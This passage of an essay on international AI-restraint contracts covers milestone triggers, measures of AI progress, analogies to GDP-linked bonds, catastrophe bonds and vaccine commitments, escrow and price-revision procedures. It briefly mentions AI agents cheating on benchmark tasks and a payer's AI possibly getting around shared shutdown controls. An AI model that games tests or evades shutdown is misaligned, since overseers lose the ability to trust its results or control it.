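A payer could offer the terms below to the patient latecomer from the earlier examples, which has a prize of 100, a discount rate of 3 percent and a catch-up rate of 0.1. The milestone stands for the arrival of AGI in another country, and all the amounts are invented.

| Term | Amount |
|---|---|
| Signing payment | 3 |
| Base payment | 1 at the end of each year in which inspectors confirm restraint, until the milestone or for 30 years |
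| Trigger | When AI reaches the milestone, 6 for each year since signing |
| Cap | The trigger payment never exceeds 50 |

The trigger payment grows each year because the state's chance of catching up would have grown too. The next table compares the contract's present value with the price of restraint.

| AI reaches the milestone in | Value of the contract | Price of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 | 9 |
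| 6 years | 38 | 38 |
| 15 years | 47 | 50 |
| 24 years | 44 | 44 |

The contract is worth roughly what the state would ask for, whichever date the state expects. If AI doesn't reach the milestone within 30 years, the state keeps payments worth about 22 today, even though it turned out to give up very little. The payer can budget for the contract because the cap limits its total payments to 83.

The amounts have to suit the recipient's discount rate. A state that discounts at 10 percent and expects AGI in 24 years would value this contract at 16, twice its price of 8, because it cares mostly about the early payments.

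### A trigger that nobody can dispute

The best-known milestone contract in AI was OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which covered only technology developed before AGI. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the attempts to make that definition usable. In December 2024 a news report revealed that the companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for early investors. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI.

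Six months later the companies dropped the milestone. OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* sets out payments to Microsoft that run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* puts the cap at US$38bn, a figure neither company had published.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, OpenAI was sending Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue, and most of those payments would have stopped once AGI was reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain by declaring AGI and Microsoft by denying it, which made a dispute likely. Two governments with a similar agreement would have the same problem, with more at stake and probably no court that both would obey.

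Reuters contrasts this with biotechnology takeovers, where the buyer often promises an extra payment if the FDA approves a treatment by a certain date. This trigger works well because the FDA makes its decision regardless of the contract. No equivalent body certifies AI progress, so the parties have to choose among measures designed for other purposes.

### Four candidate measures

METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert would take to complete it. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each model attempts over a hundred software tasks, usually six times each, and reviewers check for runs in which it cheated. The definition is clear and METR has no stake in any treaty.

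The measure is weakest at the frontier, where a contract would need it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the tasks nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. If task length doubles every four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress, so a trigger near the middle of it could easily fire half a year early or late. *How to game the METR plot* objects that people draw large conclusions from very few tasks.

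The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often human reviewers judge the result at least as good as a professional's. It covers a wider range of paid work than METR's tasks, so it is a better guide to the economic part of the prize. But reviewers can disagree, and the score can't show progress beyond 100%.

AI revenue is an even closer measure of the commercial prize, and auditors already check company accounts. The parties would have to settle accounting questions, such as whether a sale through a partner counts in full. A price war could also hold revenue down while AI improved quickly, and revenue leaves out military advantage.

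A speed-up in AI research would be the best warning that the leader is about to pull away, but it is also the hardest to measure. Lifland and colleagues collected estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers. A METR experiment found a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, which is probably too low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An internal Anthropic survey gave a factor of 4.

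Those differences would move the trigger date considerably. Suppose the milestone is a speed-up of 20, Kokotajlo's estimate for an automated coder, and that the gain above 1 doubles every five months. AI would reach the milestone in about 13 months if the current speed-up is 4, but in about 33 months if it is 1.2.

| Measure | Clarity | Who could distort it | Link to the value forgone | During a joint pause |
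|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's task length | Clear definition, wide margin of error | Developers, by withholding models or training for the test | Strong for software, weak elsewhere | Nearly flat |
| Remote Labor Index | Clear score, partly subjective judging | Developers, in the same ways | Broad for paid work, none for military use | Rises slowly as people build better tools around existing models |
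| AI revenue | Clear once the parties fix the accounting rules | Companies, by moving sales or changing prices | Strong for commerce, none for military use | Keeps rising as more people use existing AI |
| Research speed-up | Poor | Laboratories, which hold most of the data | Strong for a leader's growing advantage | Little left to measure |

Under an abstention deal, the payer usually controls the frontier and therefore the measurement. If it owes money when AI reaches the milestone, it gains by hiding progress. METR publishes results only for public models, so the payer's laboratories could avoid the trigger by keeping their best model for internal use. If the payer owes money when AI misses the milestone, it gains by exaggerating progress, for instance by having laboratories train models on tasks similar to those in the test. The contract should give independent testers access to unreleased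 models. It should also fix the test procedure in advance because, as Scholefield and colleagues point out, changing the prompt can significantly alter a model's score.

During a joint pause, measures of AI progress no longer reflect the recipient's loss. The length of tasks AI can complete would hardly change, so a payment tied to it would never come due, while revenue could pass its threshold without any new capability. A payment due if AI misses the milestone would be worse, because the pause itself would cause the miss and the payer could save money by restarting development. It seems better to make payments on a fixed schedule for as long as inspectors confirm that everyone has stopped.

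For an abstention deal, revenue is probably the best main trigger. Task length or the Remote Labor Index could serve as a second one, in case companies earn little from a model they keep to themselves. None of these measures captures military capability, so a recipient that mainly fears a rival's army would need a larger base payment.

### Betting on a disagreement

The sample contract pays most when AI advances. A payer might prefer the opposite if it expects faster progress than the recipient does.

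Suppose the payer sees a 60 percent chance that AI will reach a milestone by 2030, and the recipient sees a 20 percent chance. The payer promises to pay 100 if AI hasn't reached it by then. Without discounting, the payer expects the promise to cost 40, because it sees a 40 percent chance of having to pay. The recipient sees an 80 percent chance of collecting, so it values the promise at 80. The apparent gain of 40 comes entirely from their disagreement about the milestone.

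The recipient gets nothing if AI reaches the milestone, which is when the recipient will most regret its restraint, so this arrangement is less attractive than its low price makes it look. A rival then has powerful AI, and the recipient has neither its own programme nor compensation. The recipient's real loss may be modest if it couldn't have caught up by 2030, but that is unlikely to reassure its voters or military leaders. It also has less reason to stay in the agreement, because it has no payments left to lose.

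The recipient can insure against that regret, but the payer finds insurance expensive because it thinks the milestone is likely. The table shows four contracts that the recipient values at 60 each.

| Payment if AI reaches the milestone | Payment if AI misses it | Expected cost to the payer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75 | 30 |
| 30 | 67.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 300 | 0 | 180 |

Starting from the pure bet, each extra unit the recipient gets if AI reaches the milestone raises the payer's net expected cost by half a unit. Pure insurance costs six times as much as the pure bet. That factor is the payer's odds of the milestone (60 to 40, or 1.5) divided by the recipient's (20 to 80, or 0.25). The bet is therefore the cheaper way to satisfy the recipient unless money would be at least six times as valuable to it after the milestone as without it, which is conceivable for a country facing a hostile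 neighbour with AGI.

A recipient should also ask why the payer wants to bet, since the payer's laboratories may know of unpublished results. If the recipient raises its estimate from 20 to 40 percent because of the offer, a payment of 75 for a miss is then worth 45 to the recipient, less than the 60 it requires.

The second contract in the table seems a reasonable compromise. It costs the payer a quarter less than a flat payment, and a recipient that guessed wrong still has something to show its public.

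### GDP-linked bonds

Argentina made a bet of this kind with its creditors in 2005, when it was restructuring about $94 billion of debt and investors were losing roughly 75 percent. Some investors thought the government's growth projections were too pessimistic. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) describes how Argentina made its offer more attractive to them by adding a security that would pay in any year when GDP was above a set path and growing faster than that path, up to a total of 48 percent of the security's face value. Because the two sides disagreed about future growth, each could think the deal favored it.

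The trouble came from how growth was measured. Argentina's own statistics agency, which answers to the economy ministry, calculated GDP and later changed the base year for prices from 1993 to 2004. That change would have cut measured growth for 2008 from 6.76 to 3.10 percent. Argentina said it owed nothing for 2013, and four investors sued. The English courts ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion, and the dispute ended only in October 2024, when the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a final appeal, as City AM's *UK Supreme Court rejects hearing of Argentina’s £1bn bond case* reports.

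The contract did include a formula for changes of base year, but the two sides read it differently. AI tests change much more often than national accounts. METR introduced a larger set of tasks in early 2026 and then corrected an error in its statistical model. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the scores of recent AI models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older ones. A milestone contract therefore needs a conversion rule with worked examples and a clause on whether a correction can reverse a payment.

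Ukraine's GDP warrants show the danger of tying payments to growth without enough regard for its starting point. They paid out when growth exceeded 3 percent and GDP exceeded $125.4 billion, and payments would have been uncapped after 2025. The economy shrank by nearly 30 percent in 2022, then grew by 5.3 percent in 2023. Interfax's *Ukraine announces restructuring of GDP-linked warrants* (2025) reports that this partial recovery produced a $643 million claim. The Ministry of Finance of Ukraine's *Ukraine Completes the Restructuring of GDP-Linked Warrants* estimates that payments up to 2041 could have reached $6 billion to $20 billion. To get rid of the warrants, Ukraine exchanged $2.6 billion of them for about $3.5 billion of ordinary bonds in December 2025.

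Argentina's requirement that GDP also be above a set path would probably have prevented the claim for 2023. An AI contract should likewise pay for reaching a set level. If it paid for yearly improvement, it could pay twice for the same progress when a score fell after a correction and then recovered.

### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond pays a government or insurer when a disaster crosses a measurable threshold. Investors put up the money in advance and lose it if that happens. Early bonds had vaguer triggers, and Reuters mentions a five-year legal fight over a hurricane in 2008. Newer ones often use physical measurements, such as the air pressure at the centre of a storm.

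Jamaica has experienced both the drawback and the benefit of this precision. Its $150 million catastrophe bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl, which caused losses of about 1.1 percent of GDP in July 2024. In Fortune's *Hurricane Beryl didn’t trigger a catastrophe bond, delivering a big win* (2024), a Moody's researcher says the pressure was one or two millibars too high in one or two zones. Meenan's *Hurricane Beryl* puts the missed payment at $45 million and notes that several of the country's other disaster funds did pay. The catastrophe bond paid in full after Hurricane Melissa struck in October 2025. An outside company confirmed the payment nine days after landfall, according to the World Bank's *Third Catastrophe Bond for Jamaica* (2026).

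For AI restraint, nine days is much better than Argentina's eleven years, but the recipient has to accept that the measurement will sometimes fail to reflect its real loss. Jamaica's new $200 million bond reduces this problem by paying on a sliding scale from 30 to 100 percent, though the country still misses out on $60 million if a storm falls just short of the threshold. An AI contract could avoid such a large jump by dividing the trigger payment among several levels of progress. It could also combine the trigger payment with the base payment, as Jamaica combines its bond with other instruments.

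### Advance market commitments

In an advance market commitment, donors promise to subsidise a product that meets a set standard. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of child deaths in poor countries. Manufacturers could charge at most $3.50 a dose and received a share of the fund in proportion to the supply they promised. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped to design the programme, estimate in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that the vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved 700,000 lives. They can't say how many of those lives the commitment itself saved, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

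The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières is more critical. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) finds that 82 percent of the money went to Pfizer and GSK. The two companies expanded production only as far as their contracts required, and those contracts relied on forecasts that were too low. The resulting shortages reached 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014. States would probably also do only what their contracts require. A government paid to stay below a limit on training has no reason to stop buying chips unless the contract covers those as well.

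MSF also argues that the price was too high, and that better information about costs might have lowered it. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. But the donors did not know the lowest prices the companies would accept, and a refusal would have been far worse than an overpayment. In one of their calculations, offering $3.50 was better than offering $2 even if the lower offer carried only a 4 percent risk of refusal. A payer that believes a rival's AI programme could cause a catastrophe faces the same imbalance, so it should offer somewhat more than its best estimate of the price the rival would accept.

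### The windfall clause

The windfall clause is a proposal for AI companies to promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with brackets like those of an income tax, but with profits measured as a share of world economic output.

| Company's annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that it gives away |
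|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe about $488 billion. The amount owed rises smoothly with profits, so no single dollar of profit gives the company a strong reason to cheat. The thresholds are set as shares of world output, so they rise if AI makes the whole economy much larger, whereas a fixed sum such as the $100 billion in OpenAI's old contract could become easy to reach.

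O'Keefe and colleagues want companies to start small payments well before a windfall. The payments would get both sides used to the arrangement and make it harder for a company to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The base payment in the sample contract could do the same for states. The large payments remain untested, because no company is known to have earned 1 percent of world output. Tan suggests that rival states could adopt such a clause by treaty.

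### Early or late payment

If the payer pays everything on the day AGI arrives, the recipient's discount rate doesn't affect the price. With AGI six years away, the patient state wants 38 today, the indebted state wants 25 and the short-lived leader wants 8. If the money came on the day of AGI instead, each would want 45, because each discounts the payment exactly as much as the prize it replaces.

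A payer that discounts at 3 percent would value a payment of 45 in six years at 38. It loses nothing by paying the patient state late, but it should pay the other two at once, because waiting would raise its cost from 25 or 8 to 38. If the payer is short of money and discounts at 10 percent, it gains by paying the patient state late, since the late payment then costs 25 in present value instead of 38.

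Political incentives also favor early payment. Kremer and colleagues observe that politicians may put little effort into a project whose benefits arrive only after they leave office, and suggest bundling distant targets with quick successes. A recipient's leader could present the signing payment and the first base payments as successes, even if a successor collects the rest.

Late payments give the recipient a reason to keep to the agreement, but only if it expects to receive them. If it saw a 50% chance that the payer would keep its promise, it would ask for 90 on the day of AGI instead of 45. For a payer that fully intended to pay, the present-value cost would rise from 38 to 75, so it should be willing to spend a good deal to make the promise believable.

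### Will the payer still pay after AGI?

The recipient can threaten to restart its programme before AGI, but that threat may be empty afterwards. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share. This is a good argument for signing early, but the winner will have the same incentive to break an agreement it signed years before.

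Escrow is the most direct remedy. The payer deposits the money with a third party, which releases it when AI reaches the milestone. Jamaica received its $150 million quickly, partly because investors had already handed the money over. But at the earlier exchange rate of $0.9 billion a unit, the capped trigger payment of 50 units would require a $45 billion deposit, 30 times the size of the vaccine fund.

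*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines whether the United States could use escrow to make its own promise of restraint credible, and finds several problems. If the deposit returns to the United States on a fixed date or at a certain level of AI progress, it no longer deters anything after that. Any deposit that voters would tolerate may also be small compared with the gains from powerful AI. Both problems are less serious for a payment to another state, because the deposit goes to the recipient and only has to cover the price. A third problem, that a country with powerful AI might be able to steal the deposit back, applies fully in both cases.

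The paper also suggests placing AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. American companies could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit would cost less than leaving money idle, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. The host should be a neutral country, since the recipient could use the chips to train the models it has agreed not to build.

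Equity stakes rise in value with AI progress, so the parties need no separate milestone. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one version in which a company issues bonds that convert into shares only if it earns windfall profits. The payer's government could still tax the dividends, dilute the holding or nationalise the company. If the contract includes a buyback clause, the payer could also buy back the shares just before AGI made them valuable. In May 2026 an English court upheld Greece's right to buy back its GDP-linked securities at a price set by a formula, according to *Greece Secures Landmark Ruling in €62 Billion GDP-Linked Securities Case* (2026), an announcement by Greece's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb.

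Guaranteed access to AI is worth little if the provider can switch it off. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* addresses this for the project's founding members. The project would spread its data centres across their territories, the leaders of every founding member could shut them down, and each member would hold part of the encrypted model. Countries that abstain would get none of this control, though they most need protection because they have given up the chance to build a substitute.

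Giving the recipient a share in the shutdown controls would preserve some of its bargaining power after AGI, if the payer's AI couldn't get around them. The payer might offer this to an ally, but probably not to a rival. A recipient that can't get such protection should ask for more money at the start. If it expects only a 50% chance of collecting the trigger payment, the sample contract is worth 23 to it with AGI six years away. The signing payment would have to rise from 3 to 18 to make up for that risk.

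## Revising the price when forecasts or governments change

A price that is right at signing can be wrong a year later. Milestone payments adjust for progress that has already happened, but the price of restraint also depends on what governments expect to happen next and on who governs.

Suppose the patient latecomer from the earlier examples expects AGI in 15 years when it signs. Its price is 50, and the payer spreads this evenly at 4.1 a year until AGI arrives. The table shows how well those payments fit a year later under three possible forecasts.

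| AGI now expected in | Price of continued restraint | Value of the remaining payments | Yearly payment that would match the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 35 | 5.4 |
| 14 years (no change) | 50 | 47 | 4.3 |
| 18 years | 49 | 57 | 3.5 |

If the forecast moves four years earlier, the state will receive only 35 more in payments for restraint it values at 47, so only the fear of punishment would keep it in the agreement. If the forecast moves four years later, the payer overpays by 8. The total price hardly changes in either case, but the payer has fewer years to pay it if the forecast moves earlier and more if it moves later.

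### How gas contracts handle it

Buyers and sellers of natural gas have dealt with this problem for decades, because their contracts often run for more than 20 years. According to White & Case's *The Paris Energy Series No. 2*, parties that lack a good market price usually agree on a base price and adjust it periodically by a formula. Many contracts also allow a price review, in which the parties can replace a price that no longer fits the market.

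Inside Energy & Environment's *Pricing Complexity and Predictable Disputes* (2014) explains that many contracts let a party start a price review only once every three years. Some also allow a few extra reviews, called jokers, at any time. The party requesting a review often must prove that a significant change has occurred. Mondaq's *The Law of War* describes stricter triggers that require a change nobody could reasonably have foreseen at signing. It also warns that parties without a trigger clause can be stuck with a bad price for years if a crisis comes just after a review.

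The foreseeability test would work badly for AI, and a numerical trigger would be safer. Somebody has predicted almost every possible rate of progress, so a payer could argue that any advance was foreseeable.

European gas contracts usually send price disputes to arbitration, whereas Asian ones traditionally required the parties only to "meet and discuss" the price. Natural Gas World reports that newer Asian contracts increasingly add arbitration, mainly to avoid endless discussions. Von Mehren (2013) points out in *Arbitration and Gas Pricing/LNG Disputes* that neither side in these cases claims the other broke the contract. The arbitrators therefore have to choose a price rather than decide who was at fault.

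*Reopening Price Provisions Under Long-Term Gas Supply Agreements* finds that few buyers or sellers were satisfied with price arbitration, even when they won. They objected to the arbitrators, the procedures and the decisions. Aceris Law notes that some scholars consider the outcomes unpredictable. It also says that most of these arbitrations are confidential, so the known cases may be worse than typical.

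Norton Rose Fulbright's *The transformation of the global gas industry* reports that some commentators think gas arbitration is dying out because busy trading hubs in America and Europe now provide a market price. AI restraint has no market price, so an independent forecast is probably the nearest substitute. *International Gas Contracts* (2022) finds that price reviews rarely give the parties a workable basis for broader changes. If better algorithms make a treaty's compute limit obsolete, the parties will need a separate process to change it.

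### A revision procedure

An AI agreement could copy the gas industry's combination of a routine adjustment and an occasional review. The numbers below are suggestions.

1. **Calendar.** The parties recalculate the yearly payment every January. Every third year, either side can ask to renegotiate the formula itself, including the size of the prize and the catch-up rate.
2. **Early reviews.** Each side gets two jokers for the whole term. It doesn't need one if the agreed forecast moves by three years or more, inspectors find a large group of undeclared chips, or a government changes its frontier AI policy by law or formal order.
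3. **Recalculation.** The parties write a starting arrival date and discount rate into the agreement. A named panel of forecasters answers the same question each year, using the same definition of AGI. If the panel's median moves two years earlier, so does the date in the formula.
4. **Limit.** The yearly payment can rise or fall by at most 25 percent at a time, and any remaining change waits until the next January.
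5. **Disagreement.** Restraint, inspections and the old payment all continue. After six months without agreement, an independent expert checks the inputs and runs the formula. The new amount applies from the date of the request, with interest.

Because the formula uses the change in the panel's forecast rather than the forecast date itself, a government can keep a starting date that the panel would reject. In the example above, if the forecast moves four years earlier, the formula would raise the payment from 4.1 to 5.4, or 32 percent, but the limit holds it at 5.1 for the first year. By the following January the formula gives 5.7, which is within the limit.

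The agreement should set the interest rate in the last step at the higher of the two parties' discount rates. If a payer discounts at 10 percent but owes only 3 percent interest, it saves about 7 percent of the disputed sum by delaying payment for a year.

### Why patient parties bargain harder

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that patience makes an agreement easier to enforce, because states care more about the benefits they would lose by cheating. But patient states also hold out longer for a better deal, a difficulty that no procedure can fully remove.

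In Fearon's model, two states first choose between two deals. Both prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite, and neither gets any benefit until one of them gives way. They then carry out the deal, and each is tempted to cheat. If the states don't settle at once, the average length of the standoff is:

delay = g / (r × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − g))

Here g is the yearly difference between a state's better and worse deal, and c₁ and c₂ are the two states' losses for each year without a deal. In Fearon's example, g is 1, c₁ and c₂ are both 5, and r is 10 percent, so the average delay is one year.

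Cheating doesn't pay for the state with the worse deal if the other side can detect it and respond within:

ln((a + c) / (a − z)) / r

In this formula, a is the yearly gain from undetected cheating, and z is what the state gets each year from the deal. The table uses an invented value of 20 for a, sets z to 0, and keeps Fearon's other numbers.

| Discount rate of both states | Average standoff | Slowest response that still deters cheating |
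|---|---|---|
| 3% | 40 months | 89 months |
| 10% | 12 months | 27 months |
| 28% | 4 months | 10 months |

Long standoffs aren't inevitable. Fearon notes that states can usually offer compromises, and that theoretical predictions about delay are unclear when many deals are possible. The historical evidence is suggestive. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued against giving up America's bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy couldn't keep up the arms race indefinitely. Once satellites allowed each side to check the other's missiles, the main obstacle to a treaty was disagreement over who would back down on numbers. Fearon admits that leaders' patience is hard to measure, so these cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

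In the model, limiting how far a payment can move shortens standoffs. If the limit reduces g from 1 to 0.25, the average standoff between the patient states falls from 40 months to 9. A deadline with consequences also helps. In the Kennedy Round trade talks, the key concessions came in 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress expired. Deadlines that negotiators set for themselves have been largely useless, so the procedure above ends with an expert's ruling instead of another meeting.

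### A patient party against an impatient one

Fearon gives both states the same discount rate. A simple extension is to ask how long each party would hold out for the better deal if it knew the other would then give way. The table reuses Fearon's example but varies how long the deal would bring benefits.

| The deal's benefits end after | Patient party (3%) | Impatient party (10%) |
|---|---|---|
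| 2 years | 4 months | 4 months |
| 10 years | 18 months | 13 months |
| Never | 73 months | 22 months |

When the benefits never end, the patient party can wait more than three times as long as the impatient one, so it will probably win most reviews. But Fearon finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to leave. An impatient state is already harder to deter, so a patient payer that won every review could drive an impatient recipient out of the agreement.

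If AGI ends the arrangement in two years, patience no longer gives either party an advantage, and both should settle quickly. Fearon likewise finds that states reach agreement sooner when they have less time to benefit from it. A known end date could cause a different problem, because each side would plan to cheat just before it, and then a little earlier to get ahead of the other. Fearon gives this little weight because the effect can vanish when nobody is sure of the end date. AGI's arrival date is uncertain enough for that now, but it may not be in the last months before AGI arrives.

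The shorter horizon doesn't make it easier to renegotiate terms that continue after AGI arrives. Suppose the agreement gives the recipient a share of the profits from AGI. The share in force when AGI arrives could last for decades, so both sides would have a reason to hold out for a better one even with AGI two years away. The parties should therefore settle such terms at signing and leave only the yearly payment open to revision.

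### When one party expects to grow stronger

Powell (2006) separates bargaining failures caused by missing information from those caused by an inability to commit. A state that doesn't know its rival's lowest acceptable offer can reduce the risk of refusal by offering more. Better forecasts and inspections help with missing information, but they do much less when one side is growing stronger, because that side can't credibly promise not to demand new terms later. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both sides would prefer such a promise to fighting but know it would be worthless once the rising state was dominant.

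Suppose a recipient could gain 60 by restarting its AI programme today, and the payer can pay at most 10 this year. If waiting a year would reduce the gain to 52, a payment of 8 makes up the difference. If waiting would reduce it to 20, the payer would have to pay 10 now and promise to pay another 30 later. By then the payer would be strong enough to break that promise, so the recipient restarts now, even though both might have done better with a deal.

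The party growing stronger is usually the payer in an abstention deal, but in a joint pause it may be the follower, as its chips accumulate. If the shift is gradual, frequent reviews can help because the two sides can adjust the payment in small steps as the balance of power changes, without depending on a large promise about the distant future. Reviews can't help much if automated research changes the balance within months. A clause that forbids reopening the price is only a promise, though breaking it would at least be obvious while the weaker side could still respond.

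### Ten weeks of American statements

A government's public position can change long before a treaty's next scheduled review. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September President Trump accepted a need for some regulation but blamed "negative forces" for warning of things that wouldn't happen. The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (full post in ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

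Within three weeks, Trump had announced a voluntary accord with AI companies and a federal task force on AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reports that in early November he told CBS he didn't mind guardrails, as long as they didn't leave America far behind China.

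On 19 November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that the United States would oppose attempts to stifle it. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as rejecting "globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House press pool reports, has "robust regulation". Rejecting "globalist" regulation leaves room for strict American rules, but rejecting "robust" regulation leaves little, so a review triggered by the speech could have had to establish first which word he used.

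An annual review would have caught only the last of these positions. But the tone changed more than the policy. Trump put staying ahead of China first in both September and November, and none of the five statements announced a binding limit on AI development. Formal acts were much rarer than statements. ABC News notes that he revoked the previous administration's AI order on returning to office in 2025, then took more than 16 months to issue a fuller one of his own. Most of the changes in tone would therefore not have set off a trigger based on laws and orders. Statements are still useful as early warnings, and a recipient that hears a payer's president call AI risk a hoax should check whether the next payment is in the budget.

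### How revision goes wrong

If requesting a review costs nothing, the most likely failure is that parties will constantly reopen the price. The usual sign is a series of requests over changes too small to affect the payment much, often just before an election or a payment date. Jokers limit these requests, but one shock can still reopen many agreements at once. Aceris Law links a rise in gas arbitrations to higher oil prices and the Fukushima nuclear accident, which led many parties to invoke their review clauses. A surprising new AI model could lead every recipient to request a review in the same month, so the body that settles disputes would need spare capacity.

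Governments will also skew their forecasts if those forecasts move the price. Suppose the patient latecomer privately expects AGI in 24 years, but claims at every review that it is six years away. It would collect 6.9 a year. If AGI did take 24 years, those payments would be worth 117 today, while the latecomer's true price is 44. A payer would do the opposite and claim that AGI was always distant. An arrival date that moves back by a year every year is a warning sign, although honest forecasters can make the same mistake. There is stronger evidence of misreporting if a government claims one date in the review and plans its own defence purchases around another. An independent panel removes most of this incentive, as long as neither side can replace its members alone.

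A new government may reject the method itself, especially if its predecessor signed without wide support. It might dispute the formula instead of the inputs, stop sending data to the panel, or leave the payment out of its budget. The three-year review gives such a government a chance to seek changes without leaving the agreement. If it refuses to use the procedure, the other side should keep the old terms in force only for a short, fixed period, because a payer that can suspend the method indefinitely can in effect freeze the price.

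### Frequent revision or a rigid price

A rigid price gives both treasuries a figure they can plan around, and neither side gains by holding out for better terms or biasing its forecasts. But the payer has to offer more at the start. To cover the possibility that the forecast moves four years earlier, it would have to pay the patient latecomer 5.4 a year from the first day. Over 15 years that is worth 65, compared with a price of 50. With a revisable price, the payer owes the higher amount only if the forecast moves.

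Revising the price too often makes it follow short-lived changes in forecasts. The AI Futures Project's forecast dates moved later around the start of 2026 and then earlier by April, so a payment tied to every update would have fallen and risen again within months. A yearly calculation would have avoided most of that fluctuation. For long timelines, recalculating yearly and renegotiating every three years therefore seems a sensible compromise.

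A rigid price is probably better when timelines are short. With AGI two years away, the matching payment is 8.8 a year. It rises to 9.4 if the forecast moves to one year and falls to 8.3 if it moves to three. Revision would correct an error of about 7 percent, while a six-month dispute would take up a quarter of the time left.
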